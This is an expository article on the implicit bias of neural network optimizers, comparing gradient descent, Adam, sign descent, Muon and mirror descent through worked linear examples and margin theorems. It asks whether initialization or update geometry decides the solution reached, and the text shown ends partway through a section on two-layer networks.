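# How the choice of optimizer affects which solution a neural network converges to, and whether initialization or update geometry is responsible

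## The question, the optimizers and the rival explanations

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the answers in the training data. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight, and a small step against it lowers the loss. A training run starts from random weights, called the initialization, which a random seed determines. It then computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, takes a step, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps.

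Large networks usually have more weights than their training data can determine. Suppose a model predicts 2w₁ + w₂ and its only training example has the target 2. The weights (1, 0) fit it perfectly, and so do (0, 2) and every other point on the line through them. Weight settings that fit the training data exactly are called zero-loss solutions. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studies a larger case, a 40-by-40 table that 231 numbers are enough to describe, with twice that many measurements of it. The table has 1,600 entries, so infinitely many tables fit all 462 measurements, and most of them look nothing like the original. Language models trained on trillions of words never fit their data exactly, so for them the same question concerns weight settings with about equal loss.

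Some of these solutions have different weights but compute the same function, as when two hidden units are swapped along with their connections. Other solutions agree on the training data but give different predictions on new inputs, and they may do so even when their average error on those inputs is equal. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial time series, reports cases where the test errors were too close to tell apart but the optimizer still determined which function the network learned. "The same solution" can therefore mean the same weights, the same predictions or the same accuracy, and two runs can match on one of these and differ on another.

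The loss does not distinguish between zero-loss solutions, but training reaches some of them more often than others. Researchers call this preference the implicit bias of the training procedure. Two runs that start from identical weights but use different optimizers usually end at different weights, and researchers disagree about why.

### The update rules

In the formulas below, w stands for the weights, g for the gradient on the current batch and η for the learning rate, which scales every step. The arrow means "becomes". Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest rule:

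w ← w − ηg

It uses the gradient as it comes, so a weight with a gradient a hundred times larger moves a hundred times further. SGD with momentum adds a running sum m of past gradients, in which older ones fade by a factor μ (often 0.9) at each step:

m ← μm + g, then w ← w − ηm

Steps grow in directions where successive gradients agree and largely cancel where they alternate. Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. Leaving out some start-up corrections and a small constant that prevents division by zero, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, write it as:

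m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², then w ← w − ηm/√v

Every operation applies to each weight separately. Adam divides a weight's average gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradients, so weights with tiny but consistent gradients move about as far as weights with huge ones. AdamW adds weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero at a rate λ:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηm/√v

AdamW applies weight decay directly to the weights. If the decay entered through the gradient, Adam would rescale it along with the rest of the gradient. According to *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), AdamW has become a standard baseline in deep learning.

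Muon works on whole matrices of weights. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and those amounts are its singular values. One can write any matrix M as USVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and S the singular values. In the form that *Musec* (2026) gives, with G for the gradient of a weight matrix W, Muon is:

M ← (1 − β)M + βG, split M into USVᵀ, then W ← W − ηUVᵀ

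Dropping S sets every nonzero singular value to one, so a direction that dominates the averaged gradient gets the same size step as one that contributes very little to it.

Finding U and V exactly at every step would take too much computation, so implementations approximate the result by repeatedly applying a polynomial to the matrix. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version with ten passes. After rescaling, each of the first eight turns a singular value s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. A value of 0.1 becomes about 0.34 after one pass and 0.99 after two. The last two passes use gentler coefficients to bring the values close to one.

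### What recent language models use

Several of the largest models with public weights are now trained mainly with the Muon optimizer. Moonshot AI pre-trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on 15.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) using MuonClip, a Muon variant with a safeguard against instability (*Kimi K2*, 2025). Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the announcement by Kimi (2026) describes a "Per-Head Muon" that treats each attention head separately. Attention heads are the parallel units a language model uses to relate each word to earlier ones.

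*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports the same change for the query weights. Ordinary Muon evens out the singular values of all heads together, whereas the head-wise version does so within each head. DeepSeek made the change because this suits heads that behave differently, and found that the head-wise version performed better.

Not every recent model is trained with Muon. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is unrelated to Kimi K2, lists AdamW for all six of its models, which range from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The largest was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Models trained with Muon also don't use it for every parameter. DeepSeek-V4 kept AdamW for the table that turns tokens into vectors, the final prediction layer and the normalization weights. Its successor switched the first two to a third optimizer, which balances the rows and columns of the update, partly because Adam's second running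 average used too much memory. None of these training recipes uses SGD, the subject of much of the theory.

### Update geometry

Bernstein and Newhouse give a common description of these rules. Suppose an optimizer wants the step Δw that lowers the loss most, with a penalty for long steps. It then minimizes

g·Δw + (λ/2)‖Δw‖²

Here g·Δw is the change in loss that the gradient predicts, λ now sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖Δw‖ is the length of the step. The answer depends on how one measures length, which is the choice of a norm. The best direction is the step of length one, in that norm, that overlaps most with the gradient (taken with a minus sign), and the procedure goes by the name of steepest descent under the norm. Bernstein and Newhouse worked out the solutions for several norms:

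| Norm | Length of a step | Steepest step is proportional to | Matching optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Root of the summed squares of all entries | −g | Gradient descent |
| Largest-entry | Biggest change to any single weight | −sign(g) | Sign descent, and Adam without its averages |
| Spectral | Largest singular value | −UVᵀ | Muon without momentum, and Shampoo without accumulation |

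An optimizer's update geometry is the way it turns a gradient into a step, which can often be described by a norm. The match between optimizer and norm is exact only with the running averages switched off, so in practice Adam matches the largest-entry norm only roughly. Shampoo is an older matrix optimizer closely related to Muon.

The two-weight model shows how geometry can change the outcome. Start both weights at zero. The gradient always lies along (2, 1), because the first weight has twice the influence on the prediction, so gradient descent with small steps slides in that direction until it reaches (0.8, 0.4). Sign descent changes both weights by the same amount and stops at (0.67, 0.67). Adam follows the same diagonal, since its division cancels the factor of two. Both answers fit the training example. On a new input of (0, 1), the first model predicts 0.4 and the second 0.67. Each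 optimizer has found the solution closest to the start by its own measure of length. (Muon would side with gradient descent here: a matrix with one row has a single singular value, and there is nothing to even out.)

### Speed, or kind of solution

For years, most researchers judged optimizers by how fast they trained networks. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle et al., 2025) traces this habit to an early worry about neural networks. Because their loss is not convex, critics feared that a method guided only by the local slope would get stuck in a poor local minimum. Large networks trained well anyway, and theoretical and empirical work then suggested that at scale the loss surface is nearly convex and its local minima are all about as good as the best one. If so, an optimizer only has to reach the nearest minimum quickly, and researchers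 can compare optimizers by steps, arithmetic operations or hours.

Pascanu and colleagues oppose this view. They accept that networks train reliably, but argue that the choice of optimizer also changes the properties of what a network learns. They say training begins with a short stage in which the weights jump between valleys, and different optimizers guide those jumps differently. They also distinguish the functions a network could represent from those that training can reach. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, can in theory carry out any computation, but some of the required weights may lie beyond regions where the gradient vanishes, so the network may learn less than its architecture can express.

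One example from Pascanu and colleagues concerns sparsity, the property of having many weights near zero. An existing method replaces each weight θ with a power of another variable φ. This makes small weights change slowly, so training relies on the few large ones and the rest can be removed. Pascanu and colleagues point out that one can instead keep the network unchanged and multiply each gradient entry by a power of |θ|. With small steps, the two procedures follow the same path. The optimizer then gives up some speed to reach a sparse solution. Their other main example is an experiment in which Shampoo produced more compact internal representations than SGD or AdamW from the same starting weights.

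They raise two objections to their own position. The first is that rewriting the model might achieve anything an optimizer can, so there is no need to change the optimizer. They reply that some preferences are easier to build into the update, and that someone adapting a large pre-trained model cannot change its architecture. The second is that a system should learn its preferences from data, without engineers choosing them. They reply that every training procedure already has biases, and that it is better to know what those biases are.

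The authors liken their small examples to thought experiments. The examples show that optimizers can change the kind of solution, but not how often this happens at scale. Optimizers can also reach different solutions when the loss is convex, as gradient descent and Adam do on the two-weight model. The choice of optimizer doesn't affect the solution when the minimum is unique, but a model with spare weights has no unique minimum even when its loss is convex.

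*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* recounts an earlier reason to doubt that optimizers differ only in speed. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues observed that adaptive methods (the family that includes Adam) often optimize faster than SGD but can generalize worse, meaning they do worse on new data.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

If an SGD run and an Adam run end in different places, one possible cause is the starting point. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) describe the view from dynamical systems theory that, without regularization (any pressure towards simpler or smaller weights), the initial condition determines which region the run explores and which solution it reaches. If initialization is responsible, optimizers that start from the same point should end in the same place, and changing the seed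 should matter more than changing the optimizer. Tests of this need to compare predictions as well as weights. Two seeds start a large network at distant points, and hidden units can swap roles between them, so the weights will look far apart even where the networks compute nearly the same function.

If update geometry determines the solution, each optimizer's solutions should share some property across seeds. Adam's would share one property and SGD's another, so one could tell from a finished network which optimizer had trained it. One can also use the norms to predict which optimizers should behave alike. Singh sorted nine optimizers in this way, by a property of their update rules, and the sorting matched the results on the table-recovery task.

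Both accounts assume that a run is repeatable. Training might instead amplify small disturbances, so that a different data order or a rounding error leads to different final weights. In that case, any small change should move the endpoint, and changing the optimizer is just one more disturbance. A comparison of optimizers therefore needs a noise floor, which is the difference between two runs of the same optimizer that differ only in a seed, a tiny perturbation or a small change of step size. Singh measured one on images that record many wavelengths per pixel. Adam's solutions were hundreds to thousands of times further from those of gradient descent than two gradient-descent runs with different step sizes were from each other. Instability cannot explain a gap that large, though the models were products of two matrices, which are much simpler than deep networks.

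Another possible explanation is the training settings (learning rate, batch size, weight decay and length of training). A learning rate that suits Adam may be far too small for SGD, so comparing them at one shared value confuses the effect of the update rule with the effect of tuning. If the settings are responsible, retuning should remove the difference between optimizers. Das and colleagues report something close to this for image classifiers. Under SGD with a low learning rate, test accuracy depended heavily on the initialization scale, the overall size of the random starting weights, but under Adam and Muon it depended on it only slightly. A well-tuned SGD recipe removed the dependence. However, equal accuracy after retuning doesn't show that the optimizers reached the same solution, since two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual inputs.

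A fifth view gives the optimizer a smaller role. Work reviewed by Das and colleagues has found that networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones, a tendency that comes from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalize well might fill most of the available space. If so, a zero-loss network drawn at random should do about as well on new data as a trained one, and all reasonable optimizers should give broadly similar results. The optimizer could still have smaller effects. Das and colleagues, following Mingard and colleagues, distinguish the question of why large networks generalize at all, which architecture could explain, from the question of how to improve one that already does, where the optimizer could matter.

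The five explanations don't exclude one another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that initialization, step size, noise, preconditioning (the rescaling of gradients that Adam and Muon perform), momentum and stopping time can all affect which solution training selects. It adds that a description of "the optimizer's implicit bias" is incomplete unless it specifies how the model is parameterized, because Adam can behave differently on two parameterizations of the same function.

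### Two meanings of "basin"

Much of the debate over whether initialization or update geometry is responsible depends on the word "basin", which has two meanings in this literature. A basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which a given optimizer reaches a given solution. A linearly connected basin is a region in which the loss stays low along the straight line between two trained networks. Both depend on the loss, but only the basin of attraction also depends on the optimizer. Pascanu and colleagues use both meanings. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) uses the second when it reports that SGD's solutions occupy flatter and better connected basins than those of L-BFGS, a method that estimates curvature from past gradients.

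In the two-weight model, the two meanings of "basin" refer to different sets of points. Any mixture of two zero-loss solutions also has zero loss, so the whole line of solutions is one linearly connected basin. The basins of attraction, however, depend on the optimizer. Gradient descent reaches (0.8, 0.4) from every point on the line through it with slope one half, and Adam reaches (0.67, 0.67) from every point on the line through it with slope one. The starting point (0, 0) lies on both lines, so it is in the basin of (0.8, 0.4) under gradient descent and the basin of (0.67, 0.67) under Adam. Saying that "the initialization determined the basin" therefore leaves out the optimizer's role.

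This makes "initialization or geometry" partly a false choice, because the endpoint depends on both where the path starts and which direction the geometry gives it. One can still measure how far the endpoint moves when one changes and the other stays fixed, but the answer depends on the size of the change. From (0, 0), gradient descent and Adam end 0.30 apart. Moving the start to (0, 1) shifts gradient descent's endpoint by 0.89, about three times that distance, while moving it only to (0, 0.1) shifts the endpoint by 0.09, less than a third of that distance. From (0, 2), where the loss is already zero, neither optimizer moves, so both end at the same point. A claim that one factor matters more than the other holds only for a stated range of starting points and a stated set of optimizers.

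## Proofs for linear models

A linear model, like the two-weight model, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For models this simple, researchers can often prove where an optimizer will stop, and so separate the effects of the starting weights, the update rule and the settings exactly. With a squared loss, both the starting weights and the update rule affect the endpoint, but with the loss that classifiers normally use, the starting weights usually stop mattering.

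### One data point, two starts, two update rules

A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ has a single training example, with input (1, 2) and target 1. The model predicts w₁ + 2w₂, so its error is r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 1. If the loss is r²/2, the gradient is r·(1, 2). Its length and sign change with r, but it always lies along the same line. Every point with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 has zero loss.

Gradient descent starts at (0, 0), where the prediction is 0 and r is −1. Each step is a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights always have the form (s, 2s) and the prediction is 5s. The prediction reaches 1 when s = 0.2, so gradient descent stops at (0.2, 0.4). As long as the steps are small enough for the run to converge, the learning rate affects only how quickly it reaches this point.

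Sign descent adds the same amount to both weights, so they keep the form (s, s) and the prediction is 3s. The only zero-loss point on this path is (1/3, 1/3). With a fixed step size, sign descent will usually jump back and forth across that point, so the learning rate has to shrink for the run to settle.

Adam follows the same diagonal, as it did in the two-weight model, if it computes each gradient on the whole training set (a "full batch") and omits the stability constant, a small number in its denominator. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so the running average of the gradients and the square root of the running average of their squares are also multiples of (1, 2), and dividing one by the other gives two equal numbers. Momentum may carry Adam past the solution and back, but if it converges, it also ends at (1/3, 1/3).

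With initial weights (0, 1), the prediction is 2, which is 1 too high, so both rules decrease the weights. Gradient descent follows (−s, 1 − 2s) and stops at (−0.2, 0.6). Sign descent and Adam follow (−s, 1 − s) and stop at (−1/3, 2/3).

| Start | Gradient descent | Sign descent, and Adam without a stability constant |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | (1/3, 1/3) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.2, 0.6) | (−1/3, 2/3) |

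All four endpoints fit the data exactly, but each is different. Changing the update rule moves the endpoint by 0.15 in either row. Changing the start moves it by 0.45 under gradient descent and by 0.75 under the other two, so the effect of the start depends on the optimizer.

From any starting point w₀ with prediction error r₀, gradient descent ends at w₀ − (r₀/5)(1, 2), while sign descent and Adam end at w₀ − (r₀/3)(1, 1). These endpoints are about 0.15|r₀| apart, so the distance between them depends on the size of the initial error, not on how far w₀ is from zero.

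### The nearest solution, and when the rule fails

In the example, gradient descent finds the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point in Euclidean distance. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, explain why this holds for any linear model whose squared loss can reach zero. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can only move in directions that the inputs span. In all other directions, they keep their initial values. Only one zero-loss solution can be reached this way, and it is the one nearest the starting point. The argument also covers gradients on small batches, and momentum if the run starts from zero. Of the training settings, then, only the starting point affects which solution gradient descent reaches.

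Gunasekar and colleagues asked whether other optimizers follow similar rules. Mirror descent does. It applies each step to a transformed copy of the weights and then transforms back, and the transformation comes from a convex function ψ called the potential:

∇ψ(new w) = ∇ψ(w) − ηg

With ψ equal to half the sum of the squared weights, this is gradient descent. With ψ equal to the sum of w log w − w, the transformed copy is the logarithm of the weights, so each step multiplies the weights where gradient descent would add to them. Mirror descent reaches the zero-loss solution that is nearest to the start in Bregman divergence, which measures distance by the potential:

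D(w, w₀) = ψ(w) − ψ(w₀) − ∇ψ(w₀)·(w − w₀)

The natural starting point for the multiplicative version is (1, 1), where the logarithms of the weights are zero. From there, on the same data point, mirror descent keeps the weights in the form (z, z²), and z + 2z² = 1 gives z = 0.5, so it ends at (0.5, 0.25). Gradient descent ends at (0.6, 0.2), and sign descent and Adam end at (1/3, 1/3).

The rule for mirror descent holds for any learning rate at which the run converges, but this isn't true of its close relatives. Natural gradient descent follows the same path as mirror descent when its steps are tiny, but a large step moves it off that path. For example, if it takes one step from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.6) and then continues in tiny steps, it ends at about (0.51, 0.24) instead of mirror descent's (0.5, 0.25). Adding momentum directly to the weights of mirror descent also shifts the endpoint. Step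 size and momentum can therefore change the solution even when the initialization and geometry stay the same.

Steepest descent under a given norm does not always find the nearest solution as measured by that norm. Sign descent does so in the table, since no zero-loss point has a smaller largest entry than (1/3, 1/3). But Gunasekar and colleagues gave a counterexample with two training examples, the input (1, 1, 1) with target 1 and the input (1, 2, 0) with target 10, using a norm that lies between the sum of absolute values and the Euclidean norm. The endpoint changed with the step size, and even with ever smaller steps it did not approach the nearest solution.

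Sign descent breaks the rule on the same two examples. Suppose it starts from zero and takes tiny steps that shrink with the gradient. All three weights first rise to 1/3, where the model fits the first example. Fitting the second example still requires larger weights, so the first two keep rising, the first prediction overshoots, and the third weight starts to fall. At about (2.58, 2.58, −1.92), the first weight starts to fall too. The run ends at (0.33, 4.83, −4.17), whose largest absolute entry is 4.83, but (1, 4.5, −4.5) also fits both examples and its largest absolute entry is 4.5.

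The rule fails because of the way steps add up. A sum of gradient-descent steps is still a weighted sum of the inputs, which is the property that identifies the nearest solution. Sign descent discards the sizes of the gradient entries at every step, so once the signs change partway, the total movement no longer has the form that a single shortest step would have. With one data point the gradient never leaves its line, and the problem doesn't arise. (On the two examples, gradient descent also ends at (0.33, 4.83, −4.17). This is a coincidence, but it shows that two update geometries can lead to the same solution.)

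### A case where adaptive methods fail

The differences so far are small, but *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which the choice of optimizer decides whether the model learns anything useful. Besides Adam, the case covers two older adaptive methods: AdaGrad, which divides the gradient by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients, and RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum.

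The first lemma applies when all weights start at zero. The initial downhill direction for each weight is then the sum, over the training examples, of the feature times the target. If some multiple of the vector of their signs fits the data exactly, all three adaptive methods converge to that multiple. The table's example meets this condition, with signs (1, 1) and multiple 1/3.

They then designed data that meet the condition. Each example has the label +1 or −1, with +1 somewhat more common. Its first feature equals the label and is the only one that helps with new examples. Its second and third features are always 1. The remaining features include one that is switched on only for that example if the label is +1, or five if it is −1.

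An adaptive method started from zero gives every weight that affects the training predictions the same magnitude, ¼. The model predicts ¼(1 + 2 + 1) = 1 for a positive training example and ¼(−1 + 2 − 5) = −1 for a negative one, so it fits the training data perfectly. A new example's private features never appeared in training, so their weights are still zero. The prediction is therefore ¼(1 + 2) = 0.75 for a new positive example and ¼(−1 + 2) = 0.25 for a new negative one. The model classifies every new example as positive, so its error rate equals the share of negative examples, which can be arbitrarily close to one half.

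Gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, that solution puts a weight of about 0.97 on the first feature, 0.01 on each of the two constant features, and about 0.01 or less on each private feature. New positive examples score about 0.99 and new negative ones about −0.94, so all are classified correctly. All 100 training examples push the first feature's weight in the same direction, while only one example pushes each private feature's weight. Gradient descent preserves that difference, and the division in adaptive methods removes it.

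Wilson and colleagues' deliberately extreme example proves that two optimizers with the same start and the same training loss can produce a perfect classifier and a useless one. Experiments are needed to show how often real data behave this way, and theirs are discussed later with the comparisons of trained networks. The zero start also matters, because from a random start, weights on features that never appeared in training would keep their initial values under all of these optimizers and add noise to each new prediction.

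### Classification, where the start stops mattering

Most classifiers, and all the language models described earlier, train with a different kind of loss. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))). The score y(w·x) is positive when the model is right, and as it grows, the loss falls towards zero without ever reaching it. If the data are separable, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly, then scaling up those weights always lowers the loss, and training pushes the weights towards infinity. Doubling all the weights doesn't change any decision, so one compares the directions in which the weights grow.

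If the data point (1, 2) now has the label +1, gradient descent from (0, 1) follows (s, 1 + 2s), where s grows forever. The weights are (10, 21) at s = 10 and (1000, 2001) at s = 1,000, and their direction approaches (1, 2). Gradient descent approaches this direction from any start, while sign descent and full-batch Adam approach (1, 1) from any start. With this loss, the limiting direction therefore depends on the optimizer but not on the initialization.

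With more data points, the limit is a classifier with the largest possible margin, where the margin is the lowest score on the training set relative to the size of the weights. Each measure of size has its own margin:

Euclidean margin = (lowest score) / √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

Largest-entry margin = (lowest score) / (largest |wₖ|)

The Euclidean margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. The largest-entry margin is the smallest total change, summed over the features, that would push the nearest example across the boundary. On the single data point, the direction (1, 2) has the better Euclidean margin (2.24 against 2.12), but (1, 1) has the better largest-entry margin (3 against 2.5).

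Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent approaches the direction with the maximum Euclidean margin from any starting weights, given a sufficiently small learning rate. When the weights are large, an example with score q contributes to the gradient in proportion to about e^(−q), so an example with score 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with score 20. Eventually, almost all of each step comes from the lowest-scoring examples, and those steps raise the lowest score relative to the size of the weights. After t steps, the weights are roughly log t times the maximum-margin solution, plus a remainder that includes the starting weights and stays bounded for almost all datasets.

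The loss function affects whether initialization or update geometry determines the solution in two ways. Under squared loss, the gradient vanishes once the predictions match the targets, so the weights travel a finite distance and the starting point remains part of the solution. Under logistic loss, the weights travel an infinite distance, so any finite starting point becomes negligible. The exponential weighting also corrects the path during training. For exponential loss, which has the same tail as logistic loss, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent under any norm, from any starting point and with bounded steps, reaches the maximum margin for that norm. They had found no such rule for squared loss, even with tiny steps.

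Adam only approximates steepest descent, so it needs a separate proof. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that full-batch Adam without a stability constant reaches the maximum largest-entry margin. The proof requires the learning rate to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. When the learning rate is small, the gradient barely changes over the steps that Adam averages. The average gradient is then close to the current gradient, the root of the average square is close to its absolute value, and their ratio is close to its sign. They also drew ten random datasets of 50 examples with 50 features, picked the one on which the largest-entry and Euclidean maximum-margin directions differed most, and trained linear classifiers on it for a million steps. Adam reached the maximum largest-entry margin, and gradient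 descent reached the maximum Euclidean margin.

For this kind of problem, update geometry determines the solution and initialization does not, except with AdaGrad. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients stays finite because gradients shrink so fast on separable data. The early steps therefore largely determine the final values of the divisors that scale its updates, so initialization and step size can permanently affect the solution's direction. Adam uses a decaying average of squared gradients, so the early ones normally drop out.

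Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, found that Adam's divisors can freeze in effect too, depending on the learning-rate schedule. In a linear model this takes a learning rate that grows faster than the square root of the number of steps, which is hardly a realistic schedule. A constant rate still leads to the largest-entry margin, provided the gradient settles into a direction in which no entry is zero. (The thresholds shift with depth, so in deeper networks an ordinary constant rate can be enough to make the start matter.)

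### How Adam's limit depends on its settings

Adam's stability constant, usually 10⁻⁸, barely matters under the squared loss, because the run is almost at its endpoint by the time the gradient has shrunk to that size. On separable data, however, the run still has an infinite distance to go. Once the constant is much larger than the running average of gradient sizes, Adam divides every weight's gradient by nearly the same number, which makes it gradient descent with momentum. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Wang and colleagues that Adam with a fixed positive constant ends at the maximum Euclidean margin. In Zhang and colleagues' own million-step runs, though, Adam with a constant of 10⁻⁸ still reached the largest-entry margin.

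In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) resolved this conflict by working out when each result applies. They studied learning rates that shrink as 1/tᵃ, with a between 1/3 and 1. They found that the updates change first, from sign-like to gradient-like, after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)^(1/(1−a)), where ε is the stability constant. The classifier changes much later, after a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. For a = 1/2, lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ makes the updates change about four times later, but roughly squares the number of steps before the classifier changes.

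The delay arises because the weights grow to a size proportional to log(1/ε) while the updates are sign-like. Turning a long vector by a noticeable angle requires moving its tip a distance comparable to its length. This takes a very long time because the distance covered by gradient-like updates on separable data grows only logarithmically with time. In experiments with the smallest constant, 10⁻¹¹, 83% of the gap to the best Euclidean margin remained when the updates had become strongly gradient-like. For a = 1, the delay is exponential.

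So although the proofs give Adam with ε = 10⁻⁸ the same limit as gradient descent, any run of practical length on data like these will end up near the largest-entry solution. Fan and Szepesvári note that the later shift toward gradient descent's limit can improve or reduce accuracy on new data, depending on the dataset. *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent* (2026) studies a simplified Adam, without running averages, in which ε shrinks during training. The rate at which ε shrinks determines the limiting classifier.

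Batch size also matters. *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes Adam when each step uses a single example. Suppose two examples have gradients of 1 and −0.9 on one weight, and of 1 and 0.9 on another. With full batches, the gradients add up to 0.1 and 1.9, and Adam divides each total by its own size, so both weights move equally. With one example at a time, Adam keeps a running average of the squares of the separate gradients, which are the same for the two weights. It therefore divides both totals by the same number, and over a full pass through the data the second weight moves about 19 times as far as the first.

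They proved that updating on one example at a time can cancel Adam's rescaling completely. In their structured datasets, all the features of an example have the same absolute value, as in (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, −2). Adam then divides the update of every weight by the same number, and one-example-at-a-time Adam reaches the maximum Euclidean margin, assuming the loss goes to zero and the learning rate shrinks fast enough. On other datasets it reached the largest-entry solution, and on random Gaussian data it reached neither. For general data, they could describe the limit only for a simplified version of Adam, when the average of squared gradients has a very long memory.

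Not all optimizers are this sensitive to batch size. Baek and colleagues cite earlier work showing that SGD keeps its Euclidean margin at any batch size, and prove that sign descent with momentum close to 1 gets arbitrarily close to the largest-entry margin at any batch size.

Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, extended the analysis to other norms and more than two classes. On the full batch, steepest descent under the spectral norm (Muon without momentum) maximizes the margin when the size of the weight matrix is measured by its largest singular value. For small batches without momentum, they had no worst-case guarantee, and they built an example on which training fails. With momentum, small-batch training approximately maximizes the margin, and the shortfall vanishes as the batch grows or the momentum approaches 1. A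 correction that removes much of the noise from each small-batch gradient makes the result exact at any batch size, but convergence is slower.

AdamW is a separate case because weight decay stops the weights from growing forever. According to Zhang and colleagues, Xie and Li proved in 2024 that if AdamW converges, its endpoint satisfies the conditions for a best fit under a limit on the largest weight. So the largest-entry geometry appears in AdamW too.

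### Slow limits and missing basins

Most of the margin theorems describe the limit of infinitely many steps, which gradient descent approaches extremely slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that its distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. On the single data point with a learning rate of 1, gradient descent from (0, 1) has weights of about (2.7, 6.4) after a million steps, a ratio of 2.4 compared with a limit of 2. After a trillion steps the ratio would still be about 2.2. So the starting point still affects the direction of the weights in any run that someone could carry out, even though it has no effect in the limit. Sign descent moves the same distance at every step however small the gradient is. With a step size of 0.0001, it would be at (100, 101) after a million steps, very close to its limiting direction. Zhang and colleagues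 proved a similar advantage for Adam, whose margin approaches its limit at a polynomial rate when the learning rate shrinks more slowly than 1/t.

The margin results also require separable data. If the classes overlap, the logistic loss of a linear model usually has a single finite minimum, so neither the initialization nor the update rule affects which solution training converges to.

The most important limitation is that the squared and logistic losses of a linear model are convex, so they have no separate valleys. All four endpoints in the table lie in one linearly connected basin, as the solutions of the two-weight model did, and initialization affects only where on the basin's flat floor a run ends.

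For the same reason, small disturbances stay small. In the one-point example, moving the starting point shifts gradient descent's endpoint by at most the same distance, and the endpoint of sign descent or Adam by at most about 5% more than that. Proofs about linear models therefore cannot show how often deep networks amplify such disturbances, or whether the optimizer or the starting point determines which valley a run enters.

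## Proofs for small neural networks

A neural network multiplies layers of weights together, so its loss is not convex, and training from different starting weights can end in different minima. Theorists can still track the weights exactly during training in some small or idealized networks. In most of these proofs, the update rule affects which solution the network reaches. Whether the starting weights matter depends on the loss, the width of the network, the learning rate and the batch size.

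### Three clusters and a two-layer network

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with sign descent on points in a plane. Half of the points are labelled −1 and form a round cluster left of the origin. The other half are labelled +1 and form two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. In one example that meets the conditions of both main theorems, the clusters are centred at (−1.25, 0), (0.75, 1) and (0.75, −1), and each has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The vertical line x₁ = 0 separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is a wedge that opens to the left, with the negative cluster inside it.

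The network has one layer of neurons:

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + a₂·max(0, w₂·x) + …

Neuron k is a ReLU with two trainable weights, wₖ, and a fixed output weight aₖ of +1 or −1. It is active (has nonzero output) only when wₖ·x is positive. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label.

The proofs simplify training by using a linear loss, −y·f(x), so a point contributes just as much to the gradient when the network already classifies it confidently. They also average the gradient over the whole distribution (a "population gradient") rather than a finite sample, and they leave out momentum. Under these assumptions the neurons don't affect one another. The negative gradient for neuron k is aₖ times the average of y·x, where points that leave the neuron inactive count as zero. The weights grow forever, so the outcome of training is the direction each neuron's weights end up pointing in.

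In the example, gradient descent turns a neuron with output weight +1 that points along (1, 1) towards the horizontal axis. All three clusters push it to the right, including the negative cluster on the left, whose label reverses its push. The vertical pushes from the two positive clusters are in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the total push is (0.37, 0.12), about three times as far to the right as up. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, every neuron turns towards this axis from any starting direction. Neurons with output weight +1 end up pointing right and the others left. The predicted label then depends only on x₁, and the boundary is the straight line x₁ = 0.

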